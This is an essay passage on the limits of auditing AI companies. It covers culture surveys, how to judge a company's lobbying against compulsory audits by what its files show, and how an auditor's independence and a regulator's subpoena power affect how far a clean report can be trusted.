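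Culture is harder to audit. An auditor can survey staff anonymously, with questions like the Great Place to Work Institute's on whether management's actions match its words, and can check whether people who raised concerns were later denied promotion. But staff who don't complain may be content or afraid. People also behave better while an auditor is watching, and they may describe the culture they would like to have. Even an accurate survey records attitudes before anyone has had to choose between a safeguard and a billion-dollar contract.

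The verdict on Wexcombe's lobbying depends on the company's motives, which are the hardest of all to establish. Even if an auditor found only the public arguments against compulsory audits in the policy team's files, the auditor couldn't rule out a private motive. It would be more useful to examine what the company did with the information it had. If Wexcombe's own security team had advised that the audits posed no risk to its models, and the policy team kept telling legislators that they did, the auditor could find evidence of a false statement in the files, whatever the motive.

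An auditor's access and independence also affect how far a clean report can be trusted. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who asks awkward questions, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to accept a weak explanation. A state investigating a violation can demand documents that a company would never volunteer, but it usually does so after the harm has occurred. Bonta's office says OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, so even a subpoena may not produce a full account quickly.
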